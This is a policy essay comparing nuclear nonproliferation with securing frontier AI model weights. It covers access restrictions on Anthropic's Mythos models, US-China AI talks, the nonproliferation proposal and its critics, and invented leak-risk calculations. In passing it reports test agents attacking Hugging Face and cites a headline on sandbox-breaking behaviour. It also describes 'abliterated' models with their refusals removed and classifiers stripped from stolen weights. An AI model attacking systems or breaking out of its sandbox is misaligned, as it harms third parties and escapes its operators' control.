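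The shutdown also showed how much control a developer has when it has kept the weights. Anthropic received the order at 5.21 p.m. and was already removing access for all users when it published its statement that day. In March 2023, Meta could not have withdrawn LLaMA from anyone who had downloaded it.

On 26 June the Department of Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Four days later the department lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the department based this decision partly on Anthropic's promises to report security risks and work with the government on future releases, and that it reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

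Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained restricted even though export controls no longer applied to it, and Anthropic coordinated with the government on which other Glasswing partners would get it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

### Access to Mythos in late 2026

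Since then Anthropic has widened access in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a Mythos model |
|---|---|
| Early April | about 50 organisations, Mythos Preview only |
| 2 June | about 150 more organisations begin to join |
| 12 June | nobody has Mythos 5, but some organisations keep Mythos Preview |
| 26 June | around 100 US organisations regain Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code, but cannot question it directly |
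| November | security teams and life scientists can apply to use Mythos 5.2 |

The August step relied on the difference between using a model directly and receiving only a finished product. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a customer who receives only a suggested repair has much less opportunity to steer the model towards an attack. That seems right, although a list of flaws would also help an attacker who had obtained someone else's code. Anthropic intends the scans only for code that customers own.

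By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* said access was open to "vetted organizations" that apply through the company's verification programmes, but did not say how many. Access is therefore no longer limited to a fixed list of partners. In June, the company had written that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. It also expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

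Anthropic's test results suggest that the restriction now depends more on safeguards than on keeping a uniquely capable model from the public. In a test of whether models could rediscover 1,829 known software flaws, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, found 81.3 per cent with its safeguards switched off. Someone who stole the weights of Opus 5.5 could run it without Anthropic's safeguards, and would then have a tool about as good at this task as Mythos 5.1, which the company had restricted to a small group.

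A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Anthropic says that illicit distillation of Claude happens on an industrial scale, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company earlier reported that the defences it now uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. If the figure is accurate, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many attempts to collect the same amount, which is a serious obstacle for a criminal gang but perhaps not for a rich company or a state.

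### Who holds frontier weights

Someone could steal the model behind Mythos 5.2 without targeting its approved users, because Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model and is on general sale through Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some of the safeguards that separate the two products are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Someone who stole Fable's weights could run them without the classifiers. Every server with a usable copy of Fable therefore needs the same protection as one with Mythos.

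Customers of other developers may have local copies of the weights. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, reports that Mistral designs its models so that businesses can run them on their own machines. A bank may want this to keep its data on its own premises, but it then becomes responsible for guarding the weights.

| Possible holder | What is public | What is unclear |
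|---|---|---|
| Developers | They train the models and run them for customers | How many copies they keep and how many employees can reach them |
| Cloud companies | Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Fable 5.2 | Whether they store a copy that their own staff could use |
| Governments | The US government was among the users of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has promised it early access to some future models | Whether any agency has the weights |
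| Outside testers | The UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release | Whether any of them received the weights |
| Business customers | Some of Mistral's customers can run models themselves | How many have models that Mistral has not published |

A cloud company that sells access to a model does not necessarily hold its weights. It might store the full file, store an encrypted copy that its employees cannot read, or pass requests on to the developer. These arrangements carry very different risks, but a customer would notice little difference.

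Anthropic has published approximate numbers of Mythos users, but those announcements don't include the number of weight holders. NTI can list the 22 countries with weapons-usable nuclear material, even though much of its evidence comes from governments that keep their stocks secret. Without a similar list for model weights, outsiders cannot identify the holder with the weakest security or tell whether the number of holders is growing.

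### Known leaks and unseen thefts

The public evidence cannot show how many frontier models thieves copied in 2025 and 2026. The April reports about Mythos concerned people who used the model, and they are not evidence either way about whether anyone took its weights. A thief could have copied the weights by another route without affecting the forum users' access.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because people who had the files posted them publicly. A gang using a stolen model for fraud would have good reason to keep it to itself, and so would an intelligence service. Because copying a file leaves the original in place, the developer would have to detect the theft from records of who opened the file or how much data left its network. Even then, it might hesitate to tell customers and investors.

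Public leaks therefore give only a minimum count of the copies that have escaped, just as the known uranium thefts of the 1990s gave only a minimum count of thefts. The undercount may be worse for weights, because a thief who wants to use them himself doesn't need to look for a buyer.

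## The proposal to deny frontier AI to non-state actors and whether it can last

Even if one developer prevents every theft of its models, criminals can get the same abilities from a model that another company publishes. Denying frontier AI to non-state actors therefore requires cooperation among developers and among the governments that can regulate them, including rivals such as the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues in detail that rivals would cooperate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

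### Deterring states and denying terrorists

The paper recommends different policies towards states and terrorists. A state would threaten every other state if it gained sole control of a vastly superior AI or lost control of one. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage such a project, by cyberattack or even by bombing data centres, and the expectation of sabotage should discourage governments from starting one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They consider terrorists less predictable than governments, so they want to limit what terrorists can get.

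Under the proposal, governments would treat AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer. Inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations and that obsolete ones no longer worked. A chip could also estimate its location by measuring signal delays, and switch itself off in a forbidden country.

Model weights would need enough security to stop well-resourced terrorist groups, and insiders who want to release the weights for ideological reasons. The paper does not try to stop the most capable states, so it explicitly proposes denying the weights to some actors and not others. It argues that stopping those states could take years and would drive away talent, since at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. It also suggests an international ban on publishing the weights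 of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

Models that the public can use through a developer's servers would need their own safeguards. Developers would filter the models' answers, check the identity of customers who need fewer restrictions, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. Governments would test the safeguards, and the law would presume a developer partly responsible if its model helped someone cause great harm.

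Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival governments to take part out of self-interest, as the United States did when it paid to secure Russia's nuclear material through the Nunn-Lugar programme. That is a good precedent for cooperation between rivals, but Russia accepted the help when it could hardly pay its guards, and China is not in that position. Their other main precedent, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is weaker. They credit it with uniting powers to keep material from terrorists, but it barely addresses theft.

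Parts of the proposal also work against each other. Its "rogue actors" include small pariah states as well as terrorist groups, and security designed to stop terrorists may not stop a pariah state's intelligence service. The paper also lists stealing a rival's model weights as a way to sabotage its project, but each theft would give terrorists another place to steal the weights from.

### The US-China talks

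The idea reached diplomacy in May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. During President Trump's visit to Beijing, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) also quotes him as saying that China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt the financial system, and that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to repair their software.

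This was Bessent's description of a protocol that did not yet exist. The Chinese summary of the talks that Avcioglu cites stressed Taiwan.

By September non-state actors had become one concern among several. On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. Bessent and He kept US chip export controls out of the talks, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Afterwards Bessent listed both runaway AI agents and non-state actors as risks to discuss, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, from the Hong Kong outlet now財經. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which showed that a model could do damage without anyone stealing it.

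Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House later that week. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the meeting. The United States announced a dialogue on "Super Intelligence," the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, with another exchange by November and a channel for reporting incidents. China said that the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that AI must stay under human control. Neither quoted passage mentions terrorists, though misuse could include their use of AI.

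Lonergan points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI development. She considers it a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce misunderstandings between rivals. Beijing still called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

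On 10 November Bessent said that the two sides would share good practice in testing advanced models before release. 世界新聞網's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes that he did not commit to limiting the technology. Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough. Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the meeting. Bessent said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and that Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

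The two governments scheduled their next dialogue, promised in September, for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The article appeared before that date, so it does not confirm that the dialogue took place.

Of the controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*, these talks have mainly touched on model testing. None of the announcements commits either government to guard weights to a particular standard or to stop companies from publishing them. In July, Bessent said that the United States supports open-source AI (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. As long as both governments allow companies to publish weights, a protocol against theft can protect a model's abilities only until someone publishes a comparable model.

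### Toner's objection

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the reasoning behind the proposal. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a biological weapon, that some groups would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only solution is to stop such models from spreading.

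Her reason is that the best model available costs more to train each year, but once a developer has reached a certain level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A policy aimed at the frontier, such as limiting how many companies can train the most advanced models, can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But a policy against terrorism has to deny a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, and that ability comes within more people's reach every year.

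As an invented example, suppose it costs C to develop a dangerous ability for the first time, and the cost of reproducing it then falls by a factor of r each year. A group with a budget of B can afford it after t years:

t = log(C / B) / log(r)

For a group with $1 million, the most that RAND's definitions give an OC3 attacker, the results are as follows.

| Cost of developing the ability first | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls tenfold a year |
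|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $1 billion | 6.3 years | 3 years |

A tenfold increase in the original cost adds only one or two years to the wait. Most groups would not have to wait that long, because they can download a model that someone else has trained.

Toner contrasts this with nuclear weapons by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants and the large stores. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

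The IAEA's planning figure for a bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235. If that amount had halved every year, less than 0.8 kg would have been enough after five years, and Leonid Smirnov would have had enough for a bomb in the jar on his balcony in Podolsk. He actually had about a twentieth of the IAEA's figure. Nuclear technology has not developed in the way Toner imagines, so governments have been able to concentrate on large quantities. With AI, she writes, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a powerful gaming chip only a couple of years later.

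### Adaptation buffers

Toner still sees a role for governments. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could help critical infrastructure operators improve their computer security, have DNA synthesis companies screen their customers, and stockpile protective equipment for an epidemic. She offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity.

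She supports two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can keep new models private, so that openly available equivalents appear months or years later. Researchers can also identify a dangerous ability earlier, so that preparation starts before the ability has fully developed. They can do this, for instance, through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon.

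Toner favours a limited delay, and her disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than her title suggests. She reads them as wanting to deny dangerous models to terrorists indefinitely, but the version of their paper dated 14 April 2025 says that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution to malicious use" but gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. The two sides do differ in emphasis, because the paper gives far more space to controls than to how governments should use that time.

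She acknowledges that her approach could also fail. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive together and leave too little time to prepare for any of them. Or someone could find a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case defenders would have no buffer for that ability.

### How much time weight security buys

Estimates of how far publicly available models trail the frontier vary. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the gap is "at most a few months, not years", but did not say how they measured it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the gap was 5 to 22 months. Anthropic forecast that other developers would take 6 to 12 months to match Mythos, but this includes developers that do not publish their weights.

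Suppose the lag is four months. A developer finishes a model on 1 January, and another company publishes an equally capable one on 1 May. If thieves would otherwise have taken the first model's weights on the day it was finished, perfect security delays them by four months. If they would have needed until 1 March, it delays them by only two. If they would have needed until July, it makes no difference:

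time bought = lag − time the thieves would have needed, or zero if that is negative

| Time the thieves would have needed | Time bought with a 4-month lag | With a 12-month lag | With a 22-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 12 months | 22 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 months | none | 6 months | 16 months |

Theft is also not certain. If there is a 30 per cent chance that thieves would have taken the weights at a random point in the four months, perfect security delays their access by an average of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 months, or about 18 days. This average understates the benefit because the first weeks, when hardly anyone has had time to prepare, are probably the most dangerous.

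The developer could repeat this for every new model. Criminals would then always be four months behind the frontier, but they would still eventually get each ability. Even perfect weight security can therefore only delay criminals from getting the skills to make a pathogen.

Even the four-month lag holds only if nobody shortens it through distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. Guarding the weights does not prevent this. According to Güldoğan, Bessent warned Chinese companies in July 2026 that covert, "industrial-scale" distillation could lead to sanctions. The warning came from a government with a commercial interest in the matter, and it does not show how much distillation has shortened the lag.

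If a company distilled a model and published the result, a gang could benefit without doing any of the distillation itself. Distillers have fewer opportunities to copy a restricted model such as Mythos than one on general sale. Limiting who can use a model may therefore preserve the lag better than further securing its weights.

The lag also depends on which capable developer publishes first. Suppose five companies can match a new model and would publish theirs after 4, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months. If the four slowest agree never to publish, criminals still wait only four months, whereas if only the fastest agrees, they wait nine. Bunn's model of nuclear theft has the same weak-link problem. A ban on publishing dangerous models would need almost every capable developer to comply, and several of them are Chinese.

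### What permanent denial would require

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan consider what it would take to keep frontier AI from non-state actors for longer. Nuclear nonproliferation has required the IAEA, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think it was at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no physical equivalent in AI, where the main techniques are widely known.

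The essay argues that governments serious about denial would have to restrict open-weight models, and then access to capable models running on developers' own servers. Officials would need continuing authority over which models companies may release. The essay challenges supporters to say where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict the movement of researchers between countries. A system for AI would have to change as models got cheaper and new technologies raised the same questions, whereas the nuclear system did not need rebuilding every few years.

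US policy on encryption is a useful precedent because encryption software, like model weights, is a file that anyone can copy. The government restricted its export, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released his software. Courts and later administrations undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent supports the essay's doubts about enforcement more than its doubts about the danger, because encryption can hide a crime but does not teach anyone to make a pathogen.

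Kapoor and Narayanan would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand an attack and recover. They point out that automated tools have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools were also freely available to attackers, but their main use became defensive because defenders ran them on their own systems. They also concede that the internet's early years were painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

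They also admit that the US government is bad at the work resilience requires, which includes passing laws, finding money and coordinating many agencies. By contrast, it can restrict a few AI companies by executive order. This weakens the case for resilience as an alternative to denial. If the government is unlikely to prepare the country's hospitals in four months, it may need a longer delay, but a longer delay is also worth less if the government will not use it to prepare.

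The essay does accept some restrictions. It describes US export controls on chips as a modest measure, and says that testing models before release could give defenders more time if the government did it well.

### Whether a few months are worth having

Supporters of denial can reply that AI does have a physical bottleneck, because training and running large models takes specialised chips that few companies can make. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power behind a model and its performance on standard tests. They infer that chip controls would substantially limit terrorists.

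That is more convincing for training models than for running them. Toner thinks chip controls could reduce the number of organisations able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but considers them useless for stopping someone from "stacking 8 GPUs in their basement". A group that has stolen or downloaded a model needs only enough GPUs, the processors that most AI models run on, to run it, and it can rent them.

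Hardware still limits how much a group can do at once. One server may be enough to answer a would-be poisoner's questions, but a gang running thousands of copies of a model to attack thousands of companies needs far more. If it rents that capacity, the cloud company may notice. Chip controls and customer checks are therefore likely to work better against large-scale cybercrime than against a single plot to make a weapon.

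The lag could also grow. If Chinese developers cannot buy enough advanced chips, they may take longer to match American models, and any developer may stop publishing its best models once they become valuable or dangerous enough. But a cheaper way of training models would shorten the lag, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that a single such breakthrough could undo a policy that relied on denial alone. A government that plans around a four-month lag should therefore expect the lag to change.

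How much a delay of months helps depends on the threat. In two months, Anthropic's partners found thousands of software flaws with Mythos Preview, although the software's owners then had to fix them and customers had to install the fixes. Defenders can also use a frontier model against attackers who have only an older one, which Toner thinks will work to some extent in some cases. Biological defences take longer. Stockpiling masks might take months, but the universal flu vaccine that she suggests investing in could take many years. A short delay therefore helps more against hackers than against biological weapons, the threat for which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a ban on publishing weights.

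## What the nuclear cases share with model weights and where they differ

Most of the methods governments used to keep nuclear weapons from non-state actors have some counterpart for model weights, but several worked only because uranium is a physical object.

| Nuclear case | What it denied | Means | Weak link | Could a loss be reversed? | Counterpart for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Weapons-usable material | Guards, barriers and alarms | Staff who missed or ignored alarms | Yes, if police found the material | Access controls on the servers that store weights |
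| Material accounting | Unnoticed removal | Measurements and records | Plants with large measurement errors | A shortfall could only prompt a search | Logs of who opened or copied the file |
| Former Soviet sites | Uranium and plutonium | Inventories, exit detectors and foreign money | Unpaid insiders | Often, since police seized much of what is known to be stolen | Help for the holder with the poorest security |
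| Khan network | Enrichment technology and weapon designs | Security clearances, export controls and ship searches | A trusted employee, then lax exporters | Yes for machines, no for files | Limits on who receives a copy |
| Pakistani scientists | Expert help | Vetting and monitoring | Retired officials | No | Vetting of current and former staff |
| Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda | Material and finished weapons | Wary officials and an untrustworthy black market | None known, as neither group got usable material | Nothing to reverse | Little, since a thief can post the file for free |
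| Removal of material | Material at poorly guarded sites | Shipment and dilution | Governments that refused | An emptied site had nothing left to lose | Deleting spare copies and offering queries instead |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI and sorts them into the early years of a new technology, strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. None of these categories is specifically about protecting material from theft, so researchers seem to have borrowed less from nuclear security than from arms control and reactor safety.

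Hatz argues that a poor fit can still be instructive, because we learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is fair, but by this reasoning no mismatch could count against making the comparison. It is more useful to ask which measures would fail and why.

The nuclear security measures aimed at people carry over best to model weights. A terrorist group can neither enrich uranium nor train a frontier model, so it has to get the uranium or the weights from someone who already has them. Smirnov at Podolsk, Khan in the Netherlands and the employee who leaked Miqu all had authorised access. Vetting staff, banning them from working alone and giving fewer people access would make insider theft of either uranium or weights harder.

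### Copying a file and taking an object

Material accounting cannot detect a copied file, because the original is still there. A developer relies instead on access logs and network monitoring, which resemble the cameras and seals at a nuclear plant. If the logs are wrong, however, the developer cannot detect the theft by measuring what remains, as a plant can.

A nuclear thief also needs to steal enough material for a bomb. The ten best-supported thefts of the early 1990s together came to less than half of one significant quantity, so even the successful thieves were far from having a bomb. If a group got enough uranium for one bomb, exploding it would use up the uranium. A gang that steals a complete set of weights has everything it needs after one theft. It can run many copies at once and sell the file to other gangs while keeping its own copy.

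Police in Prague could lock up the stolen uranium so that nobody else could use it, but police who seized a computer with stolen weights on it could not be sure that it held the only copy. Argüello (2025), who heads the Buenos Aires security foundation NPSGLOBAL, points out in *Safety is not Enough* that a model running on someone else's machines has no scalable kill switch and no central record of its use.

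Removing safeguards from such a model is also much easier than turning reactor fuel into weapons material. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist requests. The test found almost no guardrails on "abliterated" open-weight models, which users have altered so that they stop refusing requests. A thief could try to alter stolen weights in the same way.

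A thief can also steal model weights remotely. Lackner and Kara think an attacker would probably need physical access to complete an attack on the highest-risk nuclear facilities. Guards could catch him there, and he would then have to carry the material past radiation detectors. Someone who breaks into a developer's network can do it from a country that will not extradite him.

Time favours AI developers because a stolen model matters most in the months before others publish something comparable, while stolen uranium stays dangerous for decades. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon matters enormously in international politics, whereas the value of an AI model depends on how well it performs.

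### Why Khan's files are the closer parallel

The Khan network's electronic designs could be copied as easily as model weights, and the Swiss attempt to destroy them shows how hard it is to undo such a leak. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Albright's research group, the Swiss government destroyed about 500 gigabytes of nuclear-related information in some 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives.

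The institute says that the Swiss had already shared evidence with many other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA. HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says* adds that the United States had asked for copies of the blueprints. Seizing uranium reduces the amount in circulation, but investigators who seize a file usually have to copy it to study it or share it with an ally.

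Dawn cites a Swiss press report that prosecutors opposed Marco Tinner's release from custody because he might still have information on building nuclear bombs. A court released him on bail anyway. A developer that identified the person who stole its weights would have the same problem, because arresting the thief would not reveal where he had stored copies.

The parallel fails when someone tries to use the files. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did rogue network leak nuclear bomb design?* reports that Libya bought a nearly complete set of blueprints and instruction manuals for a basic warhead. Libya still had no bomb, because it had no weapons-usable material. Khan seems to have understood that his customers needed more than designs, since his 1987 offer to Iran combined centrifuge designs with a starter kit of components, according to The New World.

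Sastry and colleagues (2024) draw the same contrast in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Historical cases suggest that weapon designs are often not enough for a country to build a bomb, whereas published weights let someone with moderate expertise skip the training. A person with the weights can run the model on rented computers, but would still need uranium to build a bomb from Khan's files.

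However, a working model is not always enough to carry out an attack, so how much protection remains after a theft depends on what the thief wants to do. For a cyberattack the model may come close to being enough, because it can find the flaw and write the code to exploit it. For a biological attack the group would still need a laboratory, materials and people who can handle them. In that case the weights are closer to Khan's designs than to the uranium his customers lacked, although a model, unlike a blueprint, can also answer questions when an experiment goes wrong.

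### Commercial pressure to make more copies

A government can lock plutonium in a vault for decades and lose only the cost of guarding it, whereas a developer earns nothing from a model it locks away. According to AI Frontiers, companies have an incentive to make models widely available to make a profit, which makes it harder to stop the models from spreading.

In practice, commercial pressure leads to more copies of the weights, even though they are a company's most valuable trade secret and it can profit from many users without many weight holders. A developer with more customers needs more servers, and may let cloud companies or business customers store the weights too. Publishing the weights can even be good business for a company that makes its money from something other than access to the model.

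Governments also spread nuclear material when they supplied research reactors abroad, but they could later take the fuel back, and each return shipment reduced the amount of material at the site. A developer that gives its weights to fifty partners and later regrets it can ask them to delete the file, but it has no way to check the deletion that is comparable to weighing returned fuel.

### The number of holders and the weakest one

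Both the number of holders and the quality of their security affect the chance of a leak. If holders leak independently of one another, the calculation is:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first holder's chance of a leak in a given year, p₂ the second's, and so on. Nobody has measured these chances for AI developers or their partners, so the figures below are invented.

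| Holders and their yearly chance of a leak | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 holders at 2 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| 50 holders at 2 per cent | 63.6 per cent |
| 25 holders at 2 per cent | 39.7 per cent |
| 50 holders at 1 per cent | 39.5 per cent |
| 5 holders at 1 per cent and one at 20 per cent | 23.9 per cent |
| The same six, with the five good holders improved to 0.5 per cent | 22.0 per cent |
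| The same six, with the weak holder improved to 10 per cent | 14.4 per cent |
| The same six, with the weak holder improved to 1 per cent | 5.9 per cent |
| The five good holders alone | 4.9 per cent |

When all holders are equally secure, halving their number reduces the overall risk about as much as halving each one's chance of a leak, so the choice depends on which is easier. Five holders, each with a 2 per cent chance of a leak, have a combined risk of 9.6 per cent. For fifty holders to match that, each would have to cut its chance from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and a tenfold improvement at fifty organisations would be hard to achieve. It may be easier to persuade forty-five of them that they can do their work by sending queries instead of holding the weights, as Anthropic's partners do with Mythos.

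When one holder is much worse than the others, improving the good ones barely lowers the total risk. In the example with six holders, halving the risk at all five good ones lowers the total by only two percentage points. Removing the weak holder lowers it by 19 points, and bringing it up to the others' standard lowers it by 18. So a developer should remove a weak holder that cannot or will not improve, but letting one that does improve keep its copy adds little risk.

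The risk of a leak also grows with time. If five holders each have a 2 per cent chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is 63.6 per cent, the same as for fifty holders in one year. This growth matters less to a developer that only needs to protect a model until comparable weights are public.

The 63.6 per cent in the table assumes that leaks at different holders are independent. Suppose instead that all fifty holders use the same software, and that leaks happen only when someone finds a flaw in it that exposes every holder at once. If the chance of that is 2 per cent a year, the chance of at least one leak is also 2 per cent. Cutting the number of holders from fifty to five would not lower it, and the developer should spend its money on the software instead. Fifty simultaneous thefts of uranium would be much worse than one, because the thieves could combine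 what they took, whereas most of the damage from stolen weights comes from the first copy.

Thieves also choose their targets, so if the weak holder in the example disappears, some of those who would have attacked it will try the others. If that raises the chance of a leak at each of the remaining five from 1 to 3 per cent, the total chance is 14.1 per cent instead of 4.9. Removing the weak holder still helps, but only about half as much as in the simple calculation.

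Counting organisations can also mislead, since one company may keep the weights in a single well-guarded data centre and another in thirty.

### Whether weights or chips correspond to fissile material

Argüello calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. She argues that bomb blueprints have existed for decades and the danger lay in who could get the material. Weights, like that material, are the concentrated product of a long and expensive process. She concedes that, unlike fissile material, they are neither scarce nor hard to copy, which undermines traditional ideas of custody. She regards nuclear history as a warning and does not propose copying its institutions. Her comparison is therefore useful for identifying what to protect, but it does not provide a method of protecting it.

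Others think AI chips are the better match. Hendrycks and colleagues compare how computing power affects a model's abilities with how the amount of fissile material affects the size of an explosion. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that bombs and large AI models both require finite physical inputs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that outsiders can detect and monitor a large data centre, much as they can a nuclear power plant.

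Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect. Sastry and colleagues report that each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips. But they note that chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive.

AI Frontiers rejects both comparisons, arguing that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. It considers computing power the closest candidate but cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. It also predicts that Chinese companies will catch up in chipmaking and that more efficient methods will reduce the need for the best chips. Smuggling does not by itself rule out the comparison, since nuclear suppliers also evaded export controls for years. The prospect of needing fewer chips is a stronger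 objection, because nobody has found a way to make a nuclear bomb without fissile material.

The chip comparison suggests a way to reconcile the two main views. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed, so they liken a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The data centre produces a trained model, so the weights correspond to enriched uranium.

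On that reading, chip controls are like controls on centrifuges, which belong to nonproliferation because they limit who can produce the material. Weight security is like guarding the material once it has been made. Both are worthwhile, but weight security is more relevant to keeping frontier AI from thieves. Controls on centrifuge exports would not have stopped Smirnov, because the uranium he took already existed.
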